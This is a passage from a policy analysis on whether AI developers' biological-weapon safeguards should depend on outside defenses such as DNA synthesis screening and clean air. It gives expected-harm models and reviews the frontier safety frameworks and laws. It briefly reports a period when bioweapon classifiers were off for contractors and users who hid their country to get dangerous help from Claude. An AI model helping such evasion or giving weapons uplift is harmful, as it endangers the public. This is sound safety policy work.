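The average values are the same as in the notional case, but the expected remainder is 39% instead of 30%, and more than 90% of that remainder comes from the future in which the programs lapse. For a threat model, the chance of a lapse may matter more than a small improvement in either defense.

An outbreak can also disable the defenses against it. Patel and colleagues base their analysis on 55 functions that the US government considers critical, such as electricity and water supply, and on how much these functions rely on each other. For example, farms need fertilizer, fertilizer plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need transport. If too many workers fall ill or stay home, failures could spread from one function to the next and hamper the response. Sequencing laboratories, filter factories and vaccine plants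 also depend on these functions.

Deaths may therefore not be proportional to infections, although the formula assumes they are when it multiplies H by a fixed (1 − d). A defense that cuts infections by 40% could prevent far more than 40% of deaths if it keeps essential services running, or far fewer if those services fail anyway.

### Adaptation, AI and uncovered countries

An attacker who knows about a defense may plan around it, so values of s and d from ordinary conditions may be too high for a determined adversary. Knowing about the defense could also deter some attackers or force them to spend more time and money, which would lower N or p. A public threat model can account for adaptation by showing the result for lower values of s and d, without describing how an attacker would adapt. In the notional case, halving both s and d doubles the remaining harm from 900 to 1,800 expected deaths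 a year.

AI can change the defenses as well as the attacker's skills. If a model makes screening less effective, as in an earlier example, a single s no longer works, and the addition becomes:

N × [p₁ × (1 − s₁) − p₀ × (1 − s₀)] × (1 − d) × H

The subscript 1 marks values with the model and 0 marks values without it. With that example's values (s₀ = 0.5 and s₁ = 0.4), the added deaths in the notional case rise from 900 to 1,140. AI also strengthens defenses, for example by making customer checks cheaper and sorting alerts from sequencing. Those gains belong in s and d, but a developer should count them in its own model's favor only if defenders would not have gotten them from another model.

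Countries without defenses lower the global d. Suppose d is 0.4 in countries with a quarter of the world's people and zero elsewhere. If deaths would otherwise be spread evenly across the world's population, the global d is only 0.1, and with s at 0.5 the remaining harm is 45% instead of 30%. An analyst should therefore say whether H counts deaths in one country or worldwide, and use a d that covers the same people.

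Even a well-defended country stays exposed to outbreaks elsewhere. When R is below 1, each infected arrival starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) infections, counting the arrival. A country with 1,000 infected arrivals could therefore see 10,000 infections at an R of 0.9 but 2,000 at 0.5, so reducing R further is worthwhile even after it falls below 1.

### RAND's three scenarios

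Few public studies try to quantify what a country would need. The fullest attempt is Patel and colleagues' 2025 study for RAND, which covers three scenarios and sets requirements such as the sequencing volumes and clean-air rates described earlier. It examines how the United States could keep its roughly 16 million vital workers alive and working until a vaccine arrives, with the goal of keeping at least half of them from being incapacitated.

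| Scenario | How the pathogen spreads | Half of vital workers infected | When a vaccine arrives | Main protection studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Through the air between people; authorities notice quickly | Day 79 | 130 days after detection | Respirators and air cleaning |
| Silent | Through the air between people, long before symptoms | Day 44 | 130 days after detection | Early detection, then the same equipment |
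| Saturating | Mainly from the environment, where it multiplies | No date given | At least a year after release | Filtered shelters and protective suits |

Patel and colleagues chose pathogens close to the worst they could justify, setting the main parameters near the limits seen in nature and assuming that every infected person dies. They are not confident that a pathogen combining these traits is biologically possible. They used such severe cases as a safety margin, because equipment that works against them should also work against milder ones.

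The response, by contrast, is close to the best imaginable. In the fast scenario, authorities recognize the threat at the first death and impose full controls at once. Everyone obeys, and only vital workers meet anyone from outside their household. No worker stays home out of fear or to look after relatives. The vaccine meets a 2022 US government goal of 100 days for development and 30 more to supply the whole population. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the country may miss this goal, and that some pathogens have resisted vaccines for decades.

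The 79-day figure assumes one initial infection and a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate from China's Hubei province after the lockdown of January 2020:

t = 3.43 × log₂(0.5 × 16,000,000) = 79 days

Growing from one infected worker to eight million takes about 23 doublings. If the first death comes soon after the first infection, as the scenario assumes, the vaccine arrives about seven weeks too late. With more than one initial infection, the total would reach eight million sooner.

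In the silent scenario, infections spread unnoticed through the whole population of 340 million, doubling every 1.6 days, and half of the population is infected by day 44. Patel and colleagues judged that air cleaning and respirators already in use before any warning might work in mild cases but not reliably in the worst ones, because people would still infect each other at close range. They therefore rely on early detection to trigger the controls and equipment of the fast scenario.

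The saturating scenario needs a different formula, because R describes spread between people and here most infections come from outdoor air. Patel and colleagues calculate that vital workers would need to reduce their exposure by a factor of about 100 million over a year, and they know of no shelter tested to that standard. They recommend research first. An analyst can't carry over a d estimated for the other scenarios.

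### What the 79-day result supports

Some of the rough inputs affect the date less than they appear to. The 50% goal is arbitrary, as Patel and colleagues say, but a goal of 25% would move the date by only one doubling time, or three and a half days. Their estimate of 16 million vital workers is the average of 14 and 19 million, and using either figure would change the date by about a day. The calculation also ignores that an outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model that includes this slowing, reaching half of the workers takes just one more doubling time.

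The doubling time matters far more. To keep infections below half until day 130, it would have to rise from 3.43 days to about 5.7. If each infection leads to the next after five days, that requires cutting transmission by about a third. The partial coverage in the earlier example cuts transmission by 24%, which would delay the day infections reach half from day 79 to about day 108, a useful gain but still three weeks short. This estimate assumes that the clean air reaches the places where vital workers would catch the pathogen during a lockdown, which may be their homes.

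Even if the plan met its goal, there could still be a catastrophe, with up to eight million vital workers dead if every infection were fatal. The goal is to keep essential services running, so the study can't be used to estimate d in the formula, which is a share of deaths. It also can't be used to estimate N or p, because it gives no probabilities for any scenario.

Existing defenses fail in the fast scenario even assuming a nearly perfect response, so a slower or less united response to the same pathogen would also fail. They might still work against a milder pathogen. The proposed equipment, which includes respirators for every vital worker at $400 million to $800 million, meets the requirement only if people behave almost perfectly, so buying it would not guarantee protection. Patel and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that defending against such scenarios "should not be considered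 impossible", and they do not present their three scenarios as a complete list of threats.

Analysts can therefore use the study to test a high estimate of d for a future year. They could check whether the country would by then have the respirators, air cleaners and sequencing that the scenarios require, and lower the estimate if it would not.

Patel and colleagues also propose testing several defenses together. Some relatively isolated military sites, such as training barracks, would get respirators, air cleaning and strict controls, and researchers would compare how often ordinary respiratory viruses spread there and at similar sites without these defenses. The defenses would need redesigning if the viruses still spread at the protected sites, and even if they did not, the defenses might fail against a much more contagious pathogen.

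## How current AI safety frameworks count outside defenses

Even a careful estimate of s and d won't change a model's safeguards unless the policy governing them takes such estimates into account. Leading AI developers mostly omit outside defenses from their capability thresholds and required safeguards. Their risk estimates could more easily include these defenses, but the published ones discuss them without quantifying them, usually to explain how little society can rely on them.

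### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, now in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. It matches capability thresholds with safeguards, and two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The lower threshold covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. The higher threshold covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading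 specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

The 2023 baseline specifies the AI tools in the comparison but not the defenses. Anthropic doesn't say whether suppliers in its 2023-style world screen DNA orders as they did then, as they do now, or not at all. This hardly matters for the higher threshold, because screening doesn't change what a specialist knows. It could matter more for the lower threshold, which includes obtaining and deploying a weapon. A developer might claim that a model doesn't significantly help a novice whose order a supplier would refuse.

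Anthropic's tests don't work that way, however. The main evidence from human participants in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) is the two-day planning trial described earlier. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company applied stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. If a larger share of suppliers screened orders, this ratio would not obviously change, because it compares scores on written plans.

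Anthropic changed the higher threshold in May 2026, for reasons also unrelated to defenses. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision to "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is harder to meet, and Anthropic has since concluded that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors without meeting it.

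Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5, a model it offers only to vetted users, than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict, with some uncertainty, on Mythos 5.1, and released the related public model, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new threshold covers only the replacement of experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

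### Anthropic's test for safeguards

Once a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. This test is about actual harm, so outside defenses could in principle help a developer pass it.

Whether outside defenses count depends on whether "more likely" refers to a ratio or a difference, which Anthropic leaves open. In an earlier hypothetical example, screening that stopped half of all attempts cut a group's chance of causing an outbreak from 1 to 0.5 in 1,000 without a model, and from 3 to 1.5 in 1,000 with one. The difference halved, but the group was still three times as likely to succeed with the model as without it. Screening that stops the same share of attempts in both cases can therefore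 help a developer only if the developer measures the difference. Under either reading, cleaner air would count only if it kept some outbreaks from becoming catastrophic.

Anthropic expects such an argument to need limits on the model's behavior or quick detection of misuse, evidence that users can't reliably get around those measures, and protection of the model's weights. All of these measures concern the model. For novel weapons, the same measures have to withstand well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying threats, write policy recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. That could help build outside defenses, but the policy doesn't let Anthropic relax a safeguard once they exist.

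Anthropic's policy doesn't forbid counting outside defenses either. Anthropic used to define future safety levels by lists of required controls, but it found the lists too rigid and now asks for an argument instead. That argument can include a screening law as evidence. Each Risk Report must also estimate the risk that remains after Anthropic's own mitigations and describe any other considerations material to the analysis, and an estimate of s and d would fit among those considerations. However, reviewers have no guidance on how much credit to give these defenses.

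Anthropic does have detailed rules for a different outside condition, the behavior of other AI companies. It defines "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This kind of marginal comparison is with other available models and doesn't take defenses into account. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

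Some of Anthropic's commitments also depend on what its competitors do. For models capable enough to automate AI research, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, delaying its own work if necessary. Anthropic therefore already ties some safeguards to events outside the company, but those events happen at other AI developers, not at DNA suppliers or in public buildings.

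### What Anthropic's Risk Reports assume

In February, Anthropic rated its contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. The company distinguishes marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which is what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither measure compares the risk in a well-defended world with the risk in a poorly defended one.

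In the report, Anthropic assumes that outside defenses are weak. It argues that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack deserves priority, especially because robust defenses are so hard to build, unlike in cybersecurity. For novel weapons, it finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks. It quantifies neither judgment. Snyder-Beattie, who is more hopeful about defenses against unforeseen pathogens, would presumably disagree. For 2026, though, the assumption is easy to defend because metagenomic surveillance and far-UVC have low coverage.

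This kind of assumption needs revisiting as screening coverage grows. Anthropic lists developments that would make it reconsider its threat model, including changes in the number of potential threat actors and in how complex their task would be. A law requiring every supplier to screen would arguably change how complex that task is. Anthropic doesn't name any such law, or a level of coverage that would prompt a review.

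Anthropic's rating may already account for some DNA screening. When Anthropic writes that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack, it cites Righetti's model, which allows for existing screening. But Anthropic doesn't adopt Righetti's figures, so it's unclear how much of screening's effect the rating includes.

To indicate scale, Anthropic's report cites an estimate that COVID-19 did $16 trillion in harm to the United States. That figure reflects the buildings and disease surveillance of 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that better defenses cut the damage from a similar outbreak by a quarter. A 1% yearly chance of such an outbreak would then cost an expected $120 billion a year instead of $160 billion. Because Anthropic expresses its conclusion as "low" or "very low", an improvement of that size might not change it.

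Every safeguard the public version describes for the more capable models acts on the model or on who can use it: classifiers, user vetting, bounties for finding jailbreaks, searches for jailbreaks on sale, and protection of the weights. Anthropic redacted one section on mitigations for public safety.

### The classifier gap and the August report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low. It also corrected its February rating for known weapons from very low to low, because it had learned that an important safeguard was off for some users when it made that rating.

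The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have kept out even the less skilled attackers covered by the lower threshold.

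Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reassuring, but staff read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right ones. Anthropic also believes that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about.

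The correction shows how completely the rating depended on model-level safeguards. The rating rose when one of those safeguards turned out to have been off, although nothing had changed about DNA suppliers, laboratories or buildings.

The August report also contains some of the few numerical estimates that any developer has published for novel weapons. By Zvi's account, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone uses an existing weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Estimates of the overall risk run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three ranges gives those figures if there are ten threat actors, though Zvi doesn't report the number Anthropic assumed.

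This calculation could include screening as a lower chance that an attempt succeeds. It stops at the release, so the other three defenses can't affect the result. The top of the range is also 400 times the bottom, so halving the chance of success would be hard to notice. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI takes outside defenses into account earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires a danger to meet five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable and severe, and people must have been unable to cause it with the tools available in 2021. Its harm must also be either immediate or inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

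A pathogen has to spread for weeks or months before it reaches most of a pandemic's victims, so most of the harm is not immediate. Biology's place on OpenAI's list therefore seems to depend at least partly on the lack of feasible remedies. Read literally, the criterion might no longer cover pandemics if the world had very good surveillance and clean air almost everywhere. OpenAI does not draw this conclusion, and surveillance and clean air are not yet widespread enough to support it. But this criterion is the closest that either company's policy comes to a condition on outside defenses.

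The thresholds themselves contain no such condition. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, this sets a date for the tools but not for the defenses. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment.

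OpenAI does mention defenses when it explains that the Critical level is so serious because a novel threat could kill millions of people, with "few available societal safeguards". At that level, OpenAI would stop developing the model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and would contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Better preparedness would weaken this reason for concern, but it would not end the halt.

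OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It weighs the model's capability, the threat model and any expert advice, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk from other companies' models. An expert advising on the threat model could bring up synthesis screening. However, OpenAI's examples of arguments that a model is protected against malicious users are that the model won't help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy.

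OpenAI also has a procedure for adjusting its safeguards when another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. The procedure exists because a rival's release raises the risk present whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. A screening law would also reduce the harm that OpenAI's model adds, but the framework has no procedure for responding to one.

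### OpenAI's biodefense plan and trusted access

In June 2026, OpenAI announced a biodefense plan under which it funds resilience and promises to measure it. The measurements may help threat modelers more than the funding, because few reliable figures exist for the coverage of any outside defense. SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation sets a numerical target for faster wastewater results, which may be an example of a usable measure. For the measurements to affect a model's safeguards, OpenAI would also have to decide which results would justify which changes.

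Developers already vary their safeguards for trusted users, including people who work on defenses. OpenAI's trusted access for defenders relies on the argument that the users it admits will not misuse the model. By February, one large life-sciences company had an agreement to exempt up to 10,000 users from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic also offers a version without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances. These exceptions depend on who the user is and how securely their organization works, so a vaccine researcher in a country with universal DNA screening gets no easier access than one in a country with no screening.

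### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's wording makes it easier to count outside defenses. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Screening and clean air could both lower expected harm. However, the company judges this in "reference scenarios", so a defense counts only if those scenarios include it.

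Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes and based its test on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. A developer using that test could argue that a model doesn't enable an outcome that screening would prevent. By contrast, the main test for misuse in xAI's framework of August 2025 was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Installing far-UVC lamps throughout a city would not change that rate.

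### Industry guidance and law

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of ways to reduce biological misuse includes both societal measures and measures applied to the model. A developer can use the list to check whether it has overlooked a defense, but needs separate evidence of how much each one helps.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers the clearest opportunity to count outside defenses. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and the sources of risk they must consider include the "offence-defence balance". A signatory could therefore count screening under probability and clean air under severity. The code is less flexible about thresholds, because signatories must define levels of risk by what a model can do, but can also include risk estimates.

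California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. The law covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information that people can find in similar form without an AI model, which in effect sets a no-AI baseline. It makes no similar adjustment for outside defenses, but a developer could write one into its own framework and would then be legally required to follow it.

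In Congress, passing the two bills on DNA screening would not change what Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy requires of AI models.

### Where defenses could enter

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a level of screening, surveillance, ventilation or far-UVC at which a model needs fewer safeguards, or a level below which it needs more. Several of the other texts would let a developer adopt such a rule, but none of the provisions described here requires one.

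| Framework | Capability threshold | Required safeguards | Risk estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Not counted; AI tools of 2023 are the baseline for novel weapons | Not counted; Anthropic promises advice on detection and response | Could count as another material consideration |
| Anthropic, February Risk Report | Not counted in the planning trial | All published measures concern the model or its users | Assumes that robust defenses are hard to build |
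| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not counted, but a lack of remedies helps decide which dangers to track | Not counted; preparedness is an extra task at the Critical level | Could enter through the threat model |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Could count, through expected harm | No set level of deployment | Depends on the reference scenarios |
| Meta, February 2025 | Could count, through outcomes | No set level of deployment | Could enter through the threat scenarios |
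| xAI, August 2025 | Not counted in the main misuse test | Judged by how often the model answers restricted questions | Not counted in the main misuse test |
| EU Code of Practice | Must use capabilities; may add risk estimates | No set level of deployment | Could count, through the offence-defence balance |
| California SB 53 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

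## Arguments for and against tying safeguards to deployed defenses

No current framework requires a conditional threshold. The argument for one is short and rests on expected harm. Most objections concern what would happen once companies and governments acted on this argument, not the principle behind it.

### The argument from expected harm

The argument has four premises:

1. Model-level safeguards exist to limit the expected harm that a model adds.
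2. Outside defenses change how much harm a model adds.
3. Safeguards have costs, including costs to legitimate research.
4. A safeguard is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs its costs.

If all four are true, a safeguard may stop being worth having once the world is well defended.

The model in the earlier hypothetical case adds 3,000 expected deaths a year without defenses and 900 with them. Suppose its developer is considering two safeguards. A narrow classifier blocks requests that are clearly about weapons and prevents 60% of the added deaths. A broad block on advanced virology questions prevents half of the rest. Both also delay medical research, which causes deaths.

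| Safeguard | Deaths prevented without defenses | Deaths prevented with defenses | Deaths from delayed research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow classifier | 1,800 | 540 | 50 |
| Broad block on virology | 600 | 180 | 300 |

The narrow classifier is worth having with or without deployed defenses, but the broad block prevents more deaths than it causes only without them. So even if the argument succeeds, it supports relaxing only the safeguards that impose a heavy burden and prevent little harm. A developer would have almost no reason to relax protection of a model's weights, for example, because it barely affects researchers.

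The third premise has the least evidence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls restrictions on models blunt instruments. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder terrorists, but also students and scientists who want to fight disease. Kaelber expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before harms and wants those benefits weighed in any decision to hold the technology back. Neither source estimates how much research the safeguards prevent, so the 50 and the 300 in the table have no published counterpart.

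Some people would reject the first premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's written principles for Claude contain a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to produce biological weapons. Someone who thinks a company should never give such help would keep that prohibition even if defenses were perfect. This view supports keeping the narrow classifier, but it gives much less reason to keep the broad block, which mostly stops people who have no interest in weapons.

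### Where risk thresholds and capability thresholds differ

The argument applies directly to a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and only indirectly to a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. They warn that ignoring likelihood "can lead to overly restrictive capability thresholds", because other factors, such as society building up its defenses, may prevent the harm.

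They also want developers to state added risk in absolute terms. The same percentage increase in deaths from heart attacks and from sharks would mean very different numbers of deaths, because heart attacks kill far more people. In absolute terms, Anthropic's phrase "more likely" would refer to the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio, so the assessment would take synthesis screening into account.

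Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They propose that a company or regulator decide how much risk is acceptable, model how capabilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. The risk estimates should inform the threshold but not determine it. The modeling step should account for outside defenses. A developer would revisit the threshold when defenses changed, but would still base decisions about each AI model on capability tests.

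How much the defenses matter depends on how strict the limit on acceptable risk is. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. In the expert forecasts described earlier, AI added at least 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of epidemics and outbreaks that were mostly a hundred times as deadly. That is at least 4,000 times the most lenient limit. If outside defenses removed 70% of the added risk, the rest would still be at least 1,200 times that limit. Safeguards would then have to stop all but 1 part in 1,200 of the risk, instead of all but 1 part in 4,000, so they would have to be nearly perfect either way.

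The comparison is loose, because industrial limits usually apply to a single site or activity, while the forecasts cover AI as a whole. But it suggests that under a very strict limit, moderately good defenses would justify little relaxation of safeguards. Defenses matter more under a rule that weighs costs. In many industries, operators whose risk falls in a middle range must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Defenses shrink the benefit of each additional safeguard, so a developer would reach that stopping point sooner.

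### Adaptation and the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. They divide it into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or more costly; defense, which makes it less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage afterward. Synthesis screening is a form of avoidance because it restricts access to something an attacker needs. Surveillance and clean air are mostly remedies if the release of a pathogen counts as the initial harm.

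Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation mainly because safeguards on models will probably work less well over time. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and within two years another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, and some will release it without safeguards. This supports building defenses more directly than relaxing safeguards, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models. But they add that a well-adapted society could enjoy more of the benefits of dual-use capabilities without unacceptable risk, which is close to the conclusion of the argument above. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes a similar case, and identifies the speed at which AI spreads as the main difficulty.

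In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to proposals to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. Once one developer reaches a given capability, the cost of reproducing it drops quickly, so a restriction on it has to cover more and more people. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to expand DNA screening, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. By 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

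If Toner is right, safeguards on leading models are valuable mainly for the time they provide. Relaxing them before defenses are ready would waste that time. Keeping them long after equally capable models have spread would achieve little, even if defenses were still not ready. A conditional threshold based only on defenses could therefore keep safeguards in place after they had stopped being much use.

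Estimates of the buffer's length differ. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute) puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. The new US screening policy takes about eleven months to phase in, and factories would need 20 years to supply 10 million lamps in the notional program described earlier. Two years would be long enough for the screening policy but not for the lamps, and a few months would be too short for either. Toner accepts that the buffer may prove too short. Amodei's later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes a different way to gain time, which is to slow the improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention can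 keep up.

### Measuring defenses, and who does the estimating

Setting a conditional threshold requires evidence about deployment, and much of that evidence doesn't exist. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical minimum threshold for biological misuse and concluded that the evidence was too thin, even though they weren't trying to account for new defenses.

Defenders of conditional thresholds can reply that a rule doesn't need a precise estimate of risk, only good evidence that a defense has reached some level. In 2026, this reply works only for the detection of harmful DNA orders, where NIST's monthly tests come close to providing such evidence. Nobody publishes anything comparable for the share of orders that reach a careful supplier, or for the number of working lamps.

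How sure a developer should be that defenses are strong before dropping the broad block depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the notional case, keeping the block when defenses are strong saves 180 lives but loses 300 to delayed research, a net loss of 120. Dropping it when defenses are absent saves 300 lives but loses 600, a net loss of 300. Dropping the block is therefore better only if the chance that defenses are strong exceeds 300 ÷ (300 + 120), or about 71%. A developer that thought strong defenses only slightly more likely than not should keep the block.

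Developers would also gain from optimistic estimates of how well defenses work. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds reward low estimates of risk, and that companies can exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". For example, the illustrative range given earlier was that screening stops 12% to 61% of first attempts that depend on an order. A developer would report that 39% of the harm remains if it used the top of the range, or 88% if it used the bottom. Competition could make this worse. Anterola and colleagues point out that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger for its safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it.

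Koessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. Regulators could check a company's estimates or produce their own, and companies could be required to use outside assessors. A company could also ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate.

Physical defenses have the advantage that someone other than the AI developer can measure them. Companies usually test their own models, but a standards agency could report on screening, and a health department could report on disease surveillance. Neither would profit from a model's release, though a government that wants its AI industry to succeed might not be neutral either.

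### Local defenses and global models

A nuclear plant mostly endangers people who live near it, and Koessler and colleagues report that US safety goals consider the population within 50 miles. AI companies serve users around the world, so harm from their systems could occur anywhere, and a risk threshold may need to cover every country.

A developer might respond by relaxing safeguards only for users in well-defended countries. This would be hard to enforce because users can hide their country. Kaelber cites five cases in which people did so while asking Claude for dangerous help. It would also put other countries at risk, because a contagious pathogen released in a well-defended country can spread to them.

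Using a global average avoids both problems but can transfer risk from protected people to unprotected ones. Suppose that a model adds 3,000 expected deaths a year, spread evenly across the world, and that defenses then prevent 40% of the deaths in countries with a quarter of the population. The total falls to 2,700. If the developer relaxes its safeguards until the total is 3,000 again, the result is:

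| Countries | Before defenses | With defenses | After safeguards are relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defended (a quarter of people) | 750 | 450 | 500 |
| Undefended | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| World | 3,000 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

The undefended countries now have 250 more expected deaths than before anyone installed a filter, and their only gain is whatever benefits the less restricted model brings. Richer countries will probably install most of the equipment first, so the people made worse off would mostly be poorer.

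Regulators in other fields sometimes protect the most exposed people. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A similar AI rule would be based on the least protected countries instead of the average. It would be fairer, but it would rarely allow safeguards to be relaxed because of clean air. Screening is a more promising reason to relax them, because stopping an attempt before there is a pathogen protects people in every country.

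### Severe outcomes and redundancy

Most of the expected harm may come from a few very severe outbreaks, and outside defenses may reduce the harm from those outbreaks least. Suppose that 90% of outbreaks would kill 100,000 people and 10% would kill 10 million, and that defenses prevent 60% of the deaths in the smaller outbreaks and 5% in the larger ones. Expected deaths per outbreak fall from 1,090,000 to 986,000, or only 9.5%, because the larger outbreaks account for nearly all of them. Averaging the percentage reductions across outbreaks gives 54.5%, which overstates the protection almost sixfold.

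Engineers who plan for rare disasters usually want several independent protections, so that no single failure is fatal. Koessler and colleagues say that principles such as redundancy and defense in depth should influence capability thresholds, along with risk estimates. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described safeguards on models as necessary but insufficient. Amodei supports mandatory synthesis screening but calls it "a complement to guardrails on AI systems, not a substitute".

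Redundancy is a good reason never to remove safeguards entirely, but it doesn't show that each layer should stay equally strict however strong the others become. In the notional case, dropping the broad block would still leave the narrow classifier, the protection of the weights and the outside defenses. An estimate that accounts for severe outbreaks and for defenses failing together already includes much of the value of redundancy. It can't account for failures nobody has thought of, so some margin beyond the estimate is reasonable.

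### Spending the safety gained

People sometimes take more risks because they feel protected, such as by driving faster in a safer car. This is called risk compensation. A conditional threshold could build it into policy, since safeguards would weaken as defenses improved.

Whether relaxing safeguards cancels the benefit of outside defenses depends on the rule that limits the model's risk. With both safeguards and no outside defenses, the notional model adds 600 expected deaths a year, and defenses lower this to 180. A fixed limit of 600 would allow the developer to relax its safeguards until the model adds 600 expected deaths a year again, so the public would have paid for the defenses without becoming any safer.

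A rule based on costs and benefits gives a different result. The developer drops only the broad block, and the model then adds 360 deaths:

| Situation | Deaths the model adds | Deaths from delayed research | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
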